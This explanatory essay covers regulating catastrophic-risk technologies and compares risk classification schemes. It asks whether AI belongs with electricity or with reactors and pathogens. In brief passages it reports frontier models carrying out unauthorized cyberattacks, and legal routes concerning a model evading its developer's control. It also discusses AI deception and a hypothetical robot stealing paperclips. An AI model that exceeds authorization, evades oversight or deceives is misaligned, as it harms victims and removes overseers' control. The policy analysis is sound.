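# Regulating technologies that could cause a catastrophe, and where AI is placed among them

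## What makes a risk catastrophic

Governments usually let a new technology onto the market and regulate it later, once people know what goes wrong with it, as they did with cars and household chemicals. For a few activities, they require permission first. A company needs it before starting up a nuclear reactor, and in many countries a laboratory needs it before working with the most dangerous pathogens. The usual reason for these exceptions is that a single failure could do more damage than anyone could repair.

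People now disagree about which order suits artificial intelligence. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, have already carried out unauthorized cyberattacks. Advocacy groups, researchers and some of the industry's chief executives have urged Congress to act. In December 2026 the main federal arrangement was still a voluntary agreement between the president and the companies. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI poses ordinary risks, catastrophic ones, or both.

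### Ordinary and catastrophic risk

Kitchen fires, car crashes and collapsing ladders are ordinary risks. They happen often, and each one does limited damage. Insurers can price them because they have seen thousands of cases, courts can award victims a sum that roughly makes up for the loss, and engineers can study what failed and improve the design.

Society has done very well out of this arrangement. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, a chapter for the British government's chief scientific adviser, Beckstead and Ord (2014) point out that average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold in real terms over 150 years, while life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80. Those figures include the harm done by accidents and side effects. Technology was not the only cause of these gains, and Beckstead and Ord allow that good governance may have kept the accidents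 down. Still, anyone who wants to require permission first has to explain why this record is a poor guide.

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm so large or irreversible that nobody can compensate for it or learn from it without unacceptable losses. It is a form of what statisticians call tail risk, the low-probability, high-damage end of the range of possible outcomes. For many hazards the tail is "fat", meaning that extreme events are rare but far more common than a bell curve would predict, and one of them can do more damage than all the smaller ones together. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* traces the difficulty of predicting catastrophes to this combination of rare events and extreme outliers.

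The size of a harm is separate from whether it can be reversed. If fires destroyed a trillion dollars' worth of buildings, a country could rebuild them over some decades. A pathogen's escape may start with one infected laboratory worker, but nobody can undo the release. The most extreme category is existential risk, which Beckstead and Ord define as a threat of humanity's premature extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to its future potential.

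Catastrophic harm also tends to fall on people who did not choose to take the risk. Most of the people an escaped pathogen would kill have never heard of the laboratory it came from. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI companies do not bear the diffuse harm their systems cause to society, and that competition pushes them to put performance ahead of safeguards. Beckstead and Ord find a similar problem among countries. Everyone on Earth benefits when one government reduces the chance of a global disaster, so even a large country looking after its own citizens has reason to spend too little on it.

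### Two risks with the same expected damage

Suppose that one industry has 1,000 accidents a year, each costing $1 million. Another industry has no accidents at all, but every year it runs a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Expected damage is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, or the number of losses multiplied by the cost of each:

- 1,000 × $1 million = $1 billion a year
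- 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year

A regulator who looked only at the average would spend the same amount to remove either risk, but the two differ in how much losses vary around that average. If the accidents happen independently, the yearly count typically differs from 1,000 by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so the total cost is within a few percent of $1 billion. An insurer that collects $1.1 billion in premiums can pay every claim in all but about one year in a thousand.

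For the industry with the rare disaster, losses are zero in almost every year and a trillion dollars in the year the disaster happens. The typical deviation from the average is about $32 billion instead of $32 million. If an insurer collects the same $1.1 billion a year and the disaster happens in year 20, the insurer has saved $22 billion, or 2.2 percent of what it owes. The company responsible cannot pay the rest either, so victims or taxpayers bear the loss.

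A bigger pool wouldn't smooth this out, because pooling works across many independent risks and nobody has thousands of trillion-dollar risks to pool. A world that did would suffer several such disasters a year. A concentrated loss is also worse than a spread-out loss of the same size. Over a thousand years the accident-prone industry loses the same trillion dollars in a million pieces, and a growing economy absorbs each piece easily. When people lose nearly everything at once, each further dollar lost hurts them much more.

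### Why trial and error stops working

With 1,000 accidents a year, a regulator can experiment. A rule that prevents a tenth of them lowers the count to about 900. That drop is three times the usual yearly variation, so the improvement is visible within a year. If the rule does nothing, the regulator can replace it. Each mistake does some harm, but the harm is tolerable and the regulator can use what it learns to write better rules.

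None of this applies to rare disasters. If a safety measure halved the risk from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 2,000, nobody could detect the change in data collected over a human lifetime. Nobody could even check the original figure. If the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of fifty years without a disaster is about 95 percent. If the risk is ten times higher, the chance is still about 60 percent. Someone who initially considered the two figures equally likely would, after fifty years without a disaster, give the safer one a probability of only about 61 percent. Ruling out a risk above 1 in 1,000 a year with the usual 95 percent confidence would take nearly 3,000 years without a disaster, and the technology would have to stay the same throughout.

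Beckstead and Ord give a case where the record is long enough to judge the risk. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes had a 1-in-500 chance of wiping out the species in any century, the chance of lasting this long would be below 2 percent. The natural risk is therefore probably smaller than that. This argument doesn't work for nuclear weapons, which have existed for less than a century, or for engineered pathogens. The limited evidence about these risks comes from near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. John F. Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during that crisis at between one in three and even.

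Sometimes a society has to decide whether to use a technology with no record of its effects. Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, describes how some of the physicists preparing the first atomic test in 1945 worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Their understanding of the physics suggested that the chance was exceptionally small, but their report concluded that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The only full experiment available was to detonate a bomb, the very act whose safety was in question. They went ahead, and the atmosphere did not ignite, then or in the more than 2,000 detonations since.

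In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that the best case for acting in advance against catastrophic risks is that we cannot learn from experience with them. He does not think uncertainty sets these risks apart, and everyday regulation supports his view because it also involves uncertainty.

A new medicine is uncertain too, but a trial on a few hundred volunteers resolves much of the doubt at a risk society accepts. In slides for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, Wiener adds a political difficulty. Risk policy often follows a crisis that frightens the public, and a disaster that happens only once has no earlier crisis to prompt action.

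A further problem for AI is the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience, which *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the Lucretius problem. A town makes this mistake when it builds its flood wall only as high as the worst flood on record. The paper argues that analysts of frontier AI cannot yet list the possible disasters, let alone assign probabilities to them, and proposes systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios as a first step.

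The possibility that something might go badly wrong is not enough to justify a government ban. Wiener warns that precaution can cause a different catastrophe or distract from a worse one. *Addressing Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of a ban on deepwater drilling, which would remove a source of catastrophe but would often still be a bad idea.

### Rules before the harm and after it

Regulation before the fact applies before any harm has happened, as a speed limit applies to a driver who has never hit anyone. Regulation after the fact imposes compensation or punishment once harm has happened.

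Five tools recur in this field. Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it, as when a careless driver compensates an injured pedestrian. Licensing requires an operator to have official permission for an activity, which the authority can withdraw, as with a driving licence. Pre-approval requires a company to show an authority that a particular product is safe before releasing it, as drug makers do with a new medicine. Monitoring is ongoing observation through tests, audits and incident reports, such as regular hygiene inspections of a restaurant. A stop order is a legally binding instruction to suspend an activity, such as a health inspector's order to close a filthy kitchen.

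Liability is the only one of these tools that always comes after the harm, although the prospect of paying damages also makes people more careful beforehand. Monitoring and stop orders can come before or after the harm.

### From training to release

Staff of the California Assembly describe frontier models as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems. The models behind the leading chatbots are familiar examples. Such a model consists largely of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train it on a broad range of data so that people can adapt it to many tasks.

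During training, the developer uses a very large amount of computing power to adjust the model's weights. Further rounds usually follow, including fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good results. The weights can already be stolen at this stage, which would give the thief the model itself.

Next, the company's staff may use the model internally to write software or do research while outsiders have no access. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), treats internal use as a separate source of danger. It requires large developers to assess the risks of that use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and to send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months.

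Release comes last. The California act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, except when the main purpose is to let the third party evaluate it. A company can later switch off a model it releases through its own servers, but it cannot get back copies of weights it has published.

The five tools act at different points along this path. A licence applies to the company, so an authority could require one before training begins. Pre-approval, of the kind used for drugs, would come between internal use and release. Monitoring can run throughout, while liability applies only after somebody suffers harm. The scope of a stop order depends on its wording. The Office of Jay Obernolte (2026) announced the introduction of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, in July 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce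 suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A rule that covered only release would come too late for a model that escapes or is stolen while only the company is using it.

### The three routes in AI laws

American AI laws cover only some of the ways a model might cause a disaster. The California act lists three. A model could give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

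Lack of skill has been a barrier to making weapons, and the concern is that a model might supply that skill. Beckstead and Ord noted in 2014 that engineering a virus takes modest knowledge and equipment compared with building a nuclear weapon. They cite Australian researchers who modified mousepox in 2001 and accidentally raised its fatality rate to 60 percent, even among mice immune to the original virus. The California act leaves out information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, so it is concerned with what the model adds.

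As worded, the cyberattack route seems to exclude attacks in which a hacker directs the model at every step, because a human is then overseeing the model's conduct. The FRONTIER Act would fill part of that gap by adding help with a "cyber weapon" to the weapons route.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* list the same three routes. This is weaker confirmation than it appears, because almost all of the wording is California's. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyber offence and loss of control.

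These laws also set the threshold for "catastrophic" well below extinction, at a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Society would survive such an event and could learn from it, so the argument that trial and error fails applies fully only to much larger disasters. Near the threshold, the case for acting early rests more on the victims being outsiders. No AI incident had reached the threshold by November 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note based on the leading laboratories' incident reports. But frontier models have existed for only a few years, so this record rules out only frequent catastrophes.

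## How technologies are sorted by their potential for harm

A threshold such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage separates catastrophes from lesser accidents, but it does little to help a government choose between a ban, a licence and more research. Since the 1980s, researchers have proposed finer ways to sort dangerous technologies. One well-known scheme sorts individual risks, another sorts engineered systems, and two more cover only threats to civilisation as a whole.

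### Six classes of risk

The most detailed scheme appeared in WBGU's *World in Transition*, a report by the German Advisory Council on Global Change. (WBGU is the council's German abbreviation.) Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, explain how it works. Renn was a member of the council and Klinke a researcher there, and they did most of the work on the classification. They begin with eight criteria:

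- extent of damage
- probability of occurrence
- incertitude, or how unsure experts are about the damage and its probability
- ubiquity, or how far the damage spreads geographically
- persistency, or how long it lasts
- irreversibility, or whether anyone can restore the earlier state
- delay between the triggering event and the damage
- mobilisation, or how much fear and social conflict the risk provokes

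In *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (2006), Klinke and Renn ask whether agencies have the time to weigh so many criteria. They recommend a "traffic light" of three areas, which the 1999 paper also uses.

Experts understand the risks in the normal area well. The potential damage is limited and reversible, and wouldn't spread far or last long, so a regulator can multiply probability by damage and weigh the result against the benefits. In the intermediate area, experts are much less certain, or the damage could be enormous, global or permanent. Klinke and Renn think simple weighing doesn't protect enough against bad surprises here. Risks in the intolerable area, such as a very damaging event that is almost certain to happen, call for a ban or a rapid substitute. Of the two industries that each cause $1 billion of expected damage a year, the one with 1,000 small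 accidents belongs in the normal area, while the one that risks a trillion-dollar disaster does not.

Klinke and Renn then group risks by their most extreme features into six classes, which they name after figures from Greek myth. They leave out small accidents that together harm many people, such as car crashes.

| Class | Probability | Damage | Distinguishing feature | Examples | First priority |
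|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | Disaster is possible at any time | Nuclear energy, dams, large chemical plants | Reduce the potential for disaster |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | Experts can estimate the damage but not its probability | Earthquakes, AIDS, nuclear early-warning systems | Find out the probability |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Experts can estimate neither | BSE (mad cow disease), some genetic engineering | Apply strict precaution |
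| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain | Damage is widespread, lasting and irreversible | Persistent organic pollutants, hormone-disrupting chemicals | Develop substitutes |
| Cassandra | High | High | Damage comes long after its cause | Gradual climate change, loss of biodiversity | Strengthen long-term responsibility |
| Medusa | Low | Low | The public is far more worried than the experts | Electromagnetic fields | Build confidence |

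Each strategy addresses the main problem with its type of risk. For Damocles risks, experts know roughly what could happen and how often, so the strategy is to limit the potential damage and make the system more robust. Klinke and Renn recommend backup systems, licensing, research into safer alternatives and strict liability, under which an operator pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. For Cyclops risks, they prioritize research and monitoring, with compulsory insurance to guard against surprises in the meantime.

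The appropriate response to Pythia risks is to keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable and limit where and when people use the technology while scientists learn more. With Pandora risks, waiting for better knowledge could be a mistake because the damage may be permanent by the time that knowledge arrives. Klinke and Renn therefore want substitutes first, then limits or a complete ban.

Governments have little reason to act on Cassandra risks, because the serious damage that experts know is coming will arrive many elections from now. The proposed remedies include codes of conduct for multinational companies, funds to pay for later damage and limits on quantities. For Medusa risks, Klinke and Renn doubt that information alone will persuade anyone, and they would let the people affected take part in licensing decisions. Medusa is the most contestable class, because a regulator can put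 a risk there only by assuming that the experts are right and the public is wrong, which people who distrust the experts deny.

The scheme sorts risks rather than technologies, so one technology can appear in several classes. Nuclear power plants are in Damocles and nuclear weapons are in Cyclops. Klinke and Renn illustrate Medusa with German nuclear waste transports, which caused an uproar despite a low estimated health risk. Climate change also appears twice, with gradual warming in Cassandra and sudden, self-reinforcing warming in Pythia. AI has many uses, so it probably belongs in more than one class too.

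### Systems in which accidents are "normal"

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his scheme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal* traces the accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff could easily have handled any one alone, but together the failures produced correct yet misleading instrument readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow thinks all of it could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen the problem.

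He argues that two properties make a system prone to such accidents. One is complex interaction, in which parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see directly. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another creates links of this kind. The other is tight coupling, which means the system has no slack. Steps have to follow a fixed order without delay, and there are few substitutes for a part that fails.

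A dam is tightly coupled, but its interactions are simple, so engineers can understand a failure even if they can't stop it. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling. If a lecturer falls ill, somebody else can teach the course, and most bad decisions can be corrected a week later. Nuclear plants have complex interactions and tight coupling, so several small failures can combine and spread before anybody understands what is happening. Perrow calls the result a normal accident, meaning that it is inherent in the system, even if it is rare.

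Perrow argues that better management cannot fully solve the problem because the two properties require opposite kinds of management. Tightly coupled systems need central control because there is no time for discussion, while systems with complex interactions need decisions by the operators on the spot, because only they can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. He therefore concludes that if a system with both properties could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate a large area, society should abandon it, shrink it drastically or redesign it.

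The accident record only partly supports this conclusion. Perrow attributes the Chernobyl explosion and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, to large, avoidable mistakes. The chemical, aircraft and shipping accidents that he does count as normal caused deaths but no catastrophe. He says this is because a catastrophe also requires bad luck, such as the wrong wind direction and a large population nearby. He cites a US government estimate that the country had 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the same potential for harm as Bhopal, none of which met the remaining conditions. In a later article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Perrow (2011) gave the Fukushima nuclear disaster as an example of the cascading failures he had in mind.

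A rival school, High Reliability Theory, holds that organisations can run dangerous systems safely if they train hard, learn from experience and make safety a goal at every level. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system. According to Perrow, Sagan found High Reliability Theory inadequate. This evidence comes from a single, unusually secretive field, and Perrow concedes that commercial aviation, which is also complex, has become much safer.

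### Threats to a whole civilisation

Perrow's concern begins at hundreds of deaths, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets a far higher threshold. His paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball. He treats this as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

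The words "by default" matter. Bostrom has in mind a world like the present one, in which states cannot reliably stop every individual from doing something illegal, and no authority can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, which today would be more than a billion people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He describes four ways for a technology to cause it:

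- Type-1: mass destruction becomes so easy that some individual or small group will carry it out.
- Type-2a: powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so, as when each of two nuclear powers could win by striking first.
- Type-2b: a great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the total is devastating. Bostrom's example is a version of global warming several times worse than the real one.
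- Type-0: the technology has a hidden danger, and people who expect it to be beneficial cause a disaster by accident.

Whether a technology is a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how many people can use it and how much damage each use does. Suppose that one person in a million would use a weapon capable of destroying a city. If only 1,000 people can make it, the chance that any of them would use it is about 0.1 percent. If 500 million people can make it, around 500 of them would use it. The more damage a single use does, the fewer capable people it takes for a catastrophe to be likely. Bostrom imagines a pathogen that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release.

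In 1945, physicists feared that an atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, which Bostrom considers an ambiguous case of Type-0. If the physicists had calculated a 1 percent chance of disaster, they might still have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. The problem would then have been the race as much as the physics, and the remedy would have been an agreement between enemies.

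Baum sorts decisions rather than technologies. His "great downside dilemma" is the decision whether to use a technology that would greatly improve the human condition if it worked but could end civilisation if it failed. If the technology isn't used, people have to live with the problems it might have solved. He compares this to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. A healthy, comfortable person would refuse, but someone poor and seriously ill might accept.

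Besides artificial general intelligence, Baum's main present-day example is stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet with particles that block some sunlight. The particles drop out within about five or ten years, so someone has to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the injections, temperatures would rise rapidly when society was already weakened. Baum cites estimates that the chance of nuclear war is between 0.1 and 1 percent a year and infers that such a war is virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years. The lower estimate doesn't support this for hundreds of years, since it implies a chance of about 26 percent over 300 years, compared with 95 percent for the higher one. Either figure would still be alarming for a scheme that must run without interruption.

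According to Baum, the right choice in this dilemma depends on how likely the technology is to fail and how bad life would be without it. A government can therefore make the risk less tempting by improving conditions in other ways. For example, cutting greenhouse gas emissions reduces both the need for geoengineering and the damage if it stops. Some technologies, including nuclear fusion power, pose no such dilemma because they promise large benefits without a significant risk to civilisation.

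### Three hard cases

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can know the odds of a nuclear reactor accident. Klinke and Renn put reactors in the Damocles class because they think experts know both the probability and the damage fairly well. If Perrow is right, any such estimate is suspect, since the accidents that matter come from combinations of failures nobody has thought of. In *Beyond Body Counts*, a review of Perrow's book, the Harvard policy scholar Steven Kelman reasonably asks how far continued experience with nuclear power would make these combinations less unexpected.

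Klinke and Renn also differ from Perrow on remedies. They recommend more redundancy, while Perrow reports Sagan's argument that redundancy may do more harm than good. For risky systems such as nuclear plants, Perrow's remedies include shutting some down. He still thinks design matters, and describes Canada's reactors as reportedly safer and more forgiving than American ones, though far less efficient. Bostrom and Baum consider a meltdown a terrible accident that would fall well short of ending civilisation. On their scale, a reactor matters mainly as a possible source of material for bombs.

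Persistent organic pollutants are long-lived chemicals, such as the insecticide DDT, that spread through the environment. Only Klinke and Renn's scheme has a class designed for them. Perrow's scheme covers the factory that makes such a chemical but is of little use for the product, which can do damage without an accident. Bostrom's Type-2b fits better, because many users each release a little, but the harm would have to be far greater to reach his threshold.

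They use an imaginary substance to show how the classification can change. It starts in Pandora, because it is persistent and experts have reason to think its effects are irreversible. If regulators manage to stop it from spreading everywhere, it moves to Pythia. Once researchers can estimate the damage, it moves to Cyclops, and if they then find the probability is low, it moves to Damocles. Reducing the potential damage further could bring it into the normal area. If research instead confirms that the effects are irreversible, the substance goes straight to the intolerable area, and regulators should ban or replace it.

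Research on dangerous pathogens is harder to place, because the danger depends so much on who does it. A careful team in a secure laboratory and a terrorist group could perform the same experiment. None of Klinke and Renn's eight criteria covers who carries out the activity. But they note that human behaviour can make a probability uncertain, which is partly why they put biological weapons in Cyclops. By the same logic, the careful team's work might belong in Damocles.

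Perrow mentions genetic engineering as a possible addition to his list of risky systems. His remedies, such as moving a facility away from cities, could help with an accidental leak but would do little to stop someone who wants to cause an epidemic. Bostrom's Type-1 category concerns such people. He suggests background checks on staff at some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. But he thinks civilisation would need constant worldwide surveillance to be safe from every possible Type-1 technology, and many people would regard that as a disaster in itself.

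The number of people who would misuse a pathogen can also change without any change in the biology. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant share of those who would destroy civilisation. If so, oppressive surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to catch. His main example is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so the hypothesis still needs evidence.

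### Is the class about the technology or its safeguards?

Klinke and Renn describe disaster in the Damocles class as unlikely "due to the safety measures implemented". A government might see that reactors are in this low-probability class, conclude that the rules are too strict and remove the rules that keep the probability low. Bostrom's types also depend on current conditions, because a technology that would devastate the present world might be harmless in one with better policing or more cooperation between states. Technologies can move between Perrow's categories too. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled once planes could follow narrow, separate routes.

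Klinke and Renn would probably accept the point and deny that it is a problem. They want regulators to move risks from one class to another, which would be impossible if the class described the technology alone. This is a good answer as long as everyone remembers that the class describes the technology together with its safeguards. A regulator could make this clear by classifying each risk twice, once with the current safeguards and once without them. Comparing the results would show how much the classification depends on the safeguards, and therefore how dangerous it would be to weaken them or to export the technology to a country that lacks them.

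The second classification would often involve guesswork, because nobody runs a reactor without safeguards to test how dangerous it is. A deeper difficulty is that safeguards are part of the system. Perrow argues in *Normal Accidents* that warnings and safety devices add complexity and can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. Imagining a system without one of its safeguards might therefore make it look more dangerous in one respect and less dangerous in another.

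### Classifying what nobody understands yet

Applying the eight criteria requires a good deal of knowledge about the risk. For an established technology, Klinke and Renn expect scientists to supply the data, and the classification is then almost automatic if the experts agree. Those data may not exist for a new technology, but a government has the most freedom to choose before a technology spreads.

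Klinke and Renn's scheme partly addresses this, because not knowing what a technology will do is itself a reason to put it in the Pythia class. But almost every new technology would qualify at first, including the many that turn out to be harmless, so the class does little to distinguish dangerous technologies from harmless ones. The Pandora class is more selective, but it requires some evidence that the damage would be widespread and lasting.

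Experts can also think they know more than they do. In 1954, American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons, and certainly no more than about 8. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Bostrom says we were lucky that the error was in this calculation and not in the earlier one about igniting the atmosphere. A scheme that calls for caution only when experts admit they are uncertain would not protect against such mistakes.

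Ćirković proposes to get the knowledge earlier by mapping possible technologies, as a strategy game shows players which inventions lead to which others. Researchers could then look for dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He considers the objection that a map would miss the most surprising inventions because they have the weakest links to existing knowledge. He replies that people have often declared things impossible that later became routine, as when Orville Wright said that no flying machine would ever fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković admits that such examples do not show that the mapping problem is solvable, yet he puts the burden of proof on the sceptics. That seems too generous to his own side. A partial map could still be useful for technologies a few steps away, but a blank area on it would not be evidence of safety.

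When experts disagree, Klinke and Renn suggest structured surveys to find out whether the dispute is superficial. If it persists, they want a political body to decide after hearing from scientists and the people who would bear the risk. This process makes the classification more legitimate but doesn't supply the missing facts. A government that puts a new technology in the Pythia class still has to decide how much use to allow while it waits for better evidence, some of which may only come from using the technology.

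## Whether AI belongs with electricity or with reactors and pathogens

People compare artificial intelligence with older technologies when considering how governments should regulate it. Some compare it with electricity, which spread through the economy while governments regulated wiring and appliances. Others compare it with nuclear technology. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, as an example for AI. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have also called for an agency on that scale.

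The choice of comparison affects what the law would regulate. If AI is like electricity, rules should mostly cover how people use it, whereas if it is like nuclear technology, governments should control who can build it.

### Three properties of a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard definition in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). A general-purpose technology has three properties:

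- Pervasiveness: industries across most of the economy use it.
- Improvement: it keeps getting better and cheaper.
- Complementary invention: it helps its users invent things, and their inventions make it worth improving further.

Electricity has all three, but the third took decades to produce large gains. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, retells the history. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from installing them in existing buildings. The gains came when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

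AI is becoming pervasive. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Those figures are more than two years old, and use has grown since, but they show why counting users can exaggerate how far a technology has spread.

AI clearly meets the second condition. Its record on the third is good but uneven. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made translation apps almost trivial to build. AI may also speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials still take years.

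Nuclear technology fails the first test because it supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy and has few large uses besides energy and weapons. Research on dangerous pathogens also fails it.

The definition of a general-purpose technology can help a government judge how much society might lose from a restriction, because holding back such a technology also holds back the inventions that depend on it. The definition does not cover how much damage a single failure could do. Society could therefore lose a great deal by restricting AI, as it would with electricity, and also risk serious harm by leaving it unregulated, as it would with a reactor.

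### The argument for regulating uses

The first argument has three premises:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. The harms of such a technology arise in particular uses.
3. Governments can best reduce those harms where people use the technology.

It follows that governments should regulate uses and leave development largely free.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for grouping AI with electricity. They call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, meaning that people can and should keep it under control with familiar institutions. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products, and the slow process by which people and organisations change how they work. In their view, benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI.

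One example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the software company Epic. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It had learned to use whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as one of its signals, so in testing it was partly "predicting" what doctors already knew. A regulator would have needed to study the tool in a hospital to understand this failure, because examining machine learning in general would have revealed little about it.

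Narayanan and Kapoor say governments "can and must" regulate new high-stakes uses of AI as they appear. They point to the 2010 Flash Crash, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too fast.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding finds that countries differ greatly in their ability to spread inventions through the economy, which strongly affects their growth and power. He and Allan Dafoe argued in work on electricity that even the military effects of a general-purpose technology are broad and delayed. If Ding is right, a country can lead the world in AI research and still fall behind in growth and power because its hospitals and factories adopt AI slowly, so rules that slow adoption would have a high economic cost.

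#### Is AI really like earlier general-purpose technologies?

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's view of AI as a normal technology when it comes to jobs, but not safety. According to their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), he thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because dangerous abilities emerge that even its developers did not know about. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, also grants that Kapoor and Narayanan are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. But a version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that it does not follow from AI's gradual effects that AI is normal.

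In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply that society should treat AI as it treats other powerful general-purpose technologies, many of which, such as cars and social media, also had unforeseen effects. They say they never meant to sort technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

This answers the objection to the first premise but makes the premise less useful. If even a technology with profound and unpredictable effects counts as normal, calling AI normal cannot settle which rules it needs, so the argument for particular rules has to depend on the other two premises.

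#### Do the harms wait for deployment?

Businesses adopt AI slowly because they have to reorganise work, train staff and satisfy regulators. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a criminal with a new hacking tool doesn't have to do any of this, and say that their case about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

Harm can also happen before release. Narayanan and Kapoor originally argued that an AI system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, for example, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important. In 2026, however, AI agents entered real organisations' computer systems while developers were still testing the agents and before anyone had trusted them with important tasks.

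Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this by arguing that better-defended computer networks would stop both human attackers and misbehaving AI. They also regard deception by AI models as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. Both points may be right, but a government that accepts them must count developers' testing and internal work as "use", which brings use-based regulation much closer to regulating development.

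#### Can defences at the point of use keep up?

Narayanan and Kapoor's main alternative to restricting AI is resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their best evidence is from computer security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems. In biology, resilience could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help against attackers whether or not they used AI.

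This plan would work only if it were carried out well, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's record on resilience as underwhelming. They warn that schools, hospitals and power grids face real risk, and recall that when internet attacks were new, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They argue that the alternative, keeping AI in a few hands, is worse because it fails completely once the technology leaks.

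That is a good reason to invest in resilience under almost any view of AI, but a weaker reason to rely on resilience alone. Even if defenders eventually win, as they did with earlier hacking tools, a society has to survive until they catch up. A delay that is acceptable when the harm is a stolen database or a week without a shopping site may not be acceptable when the harm is an engineered pandemic.

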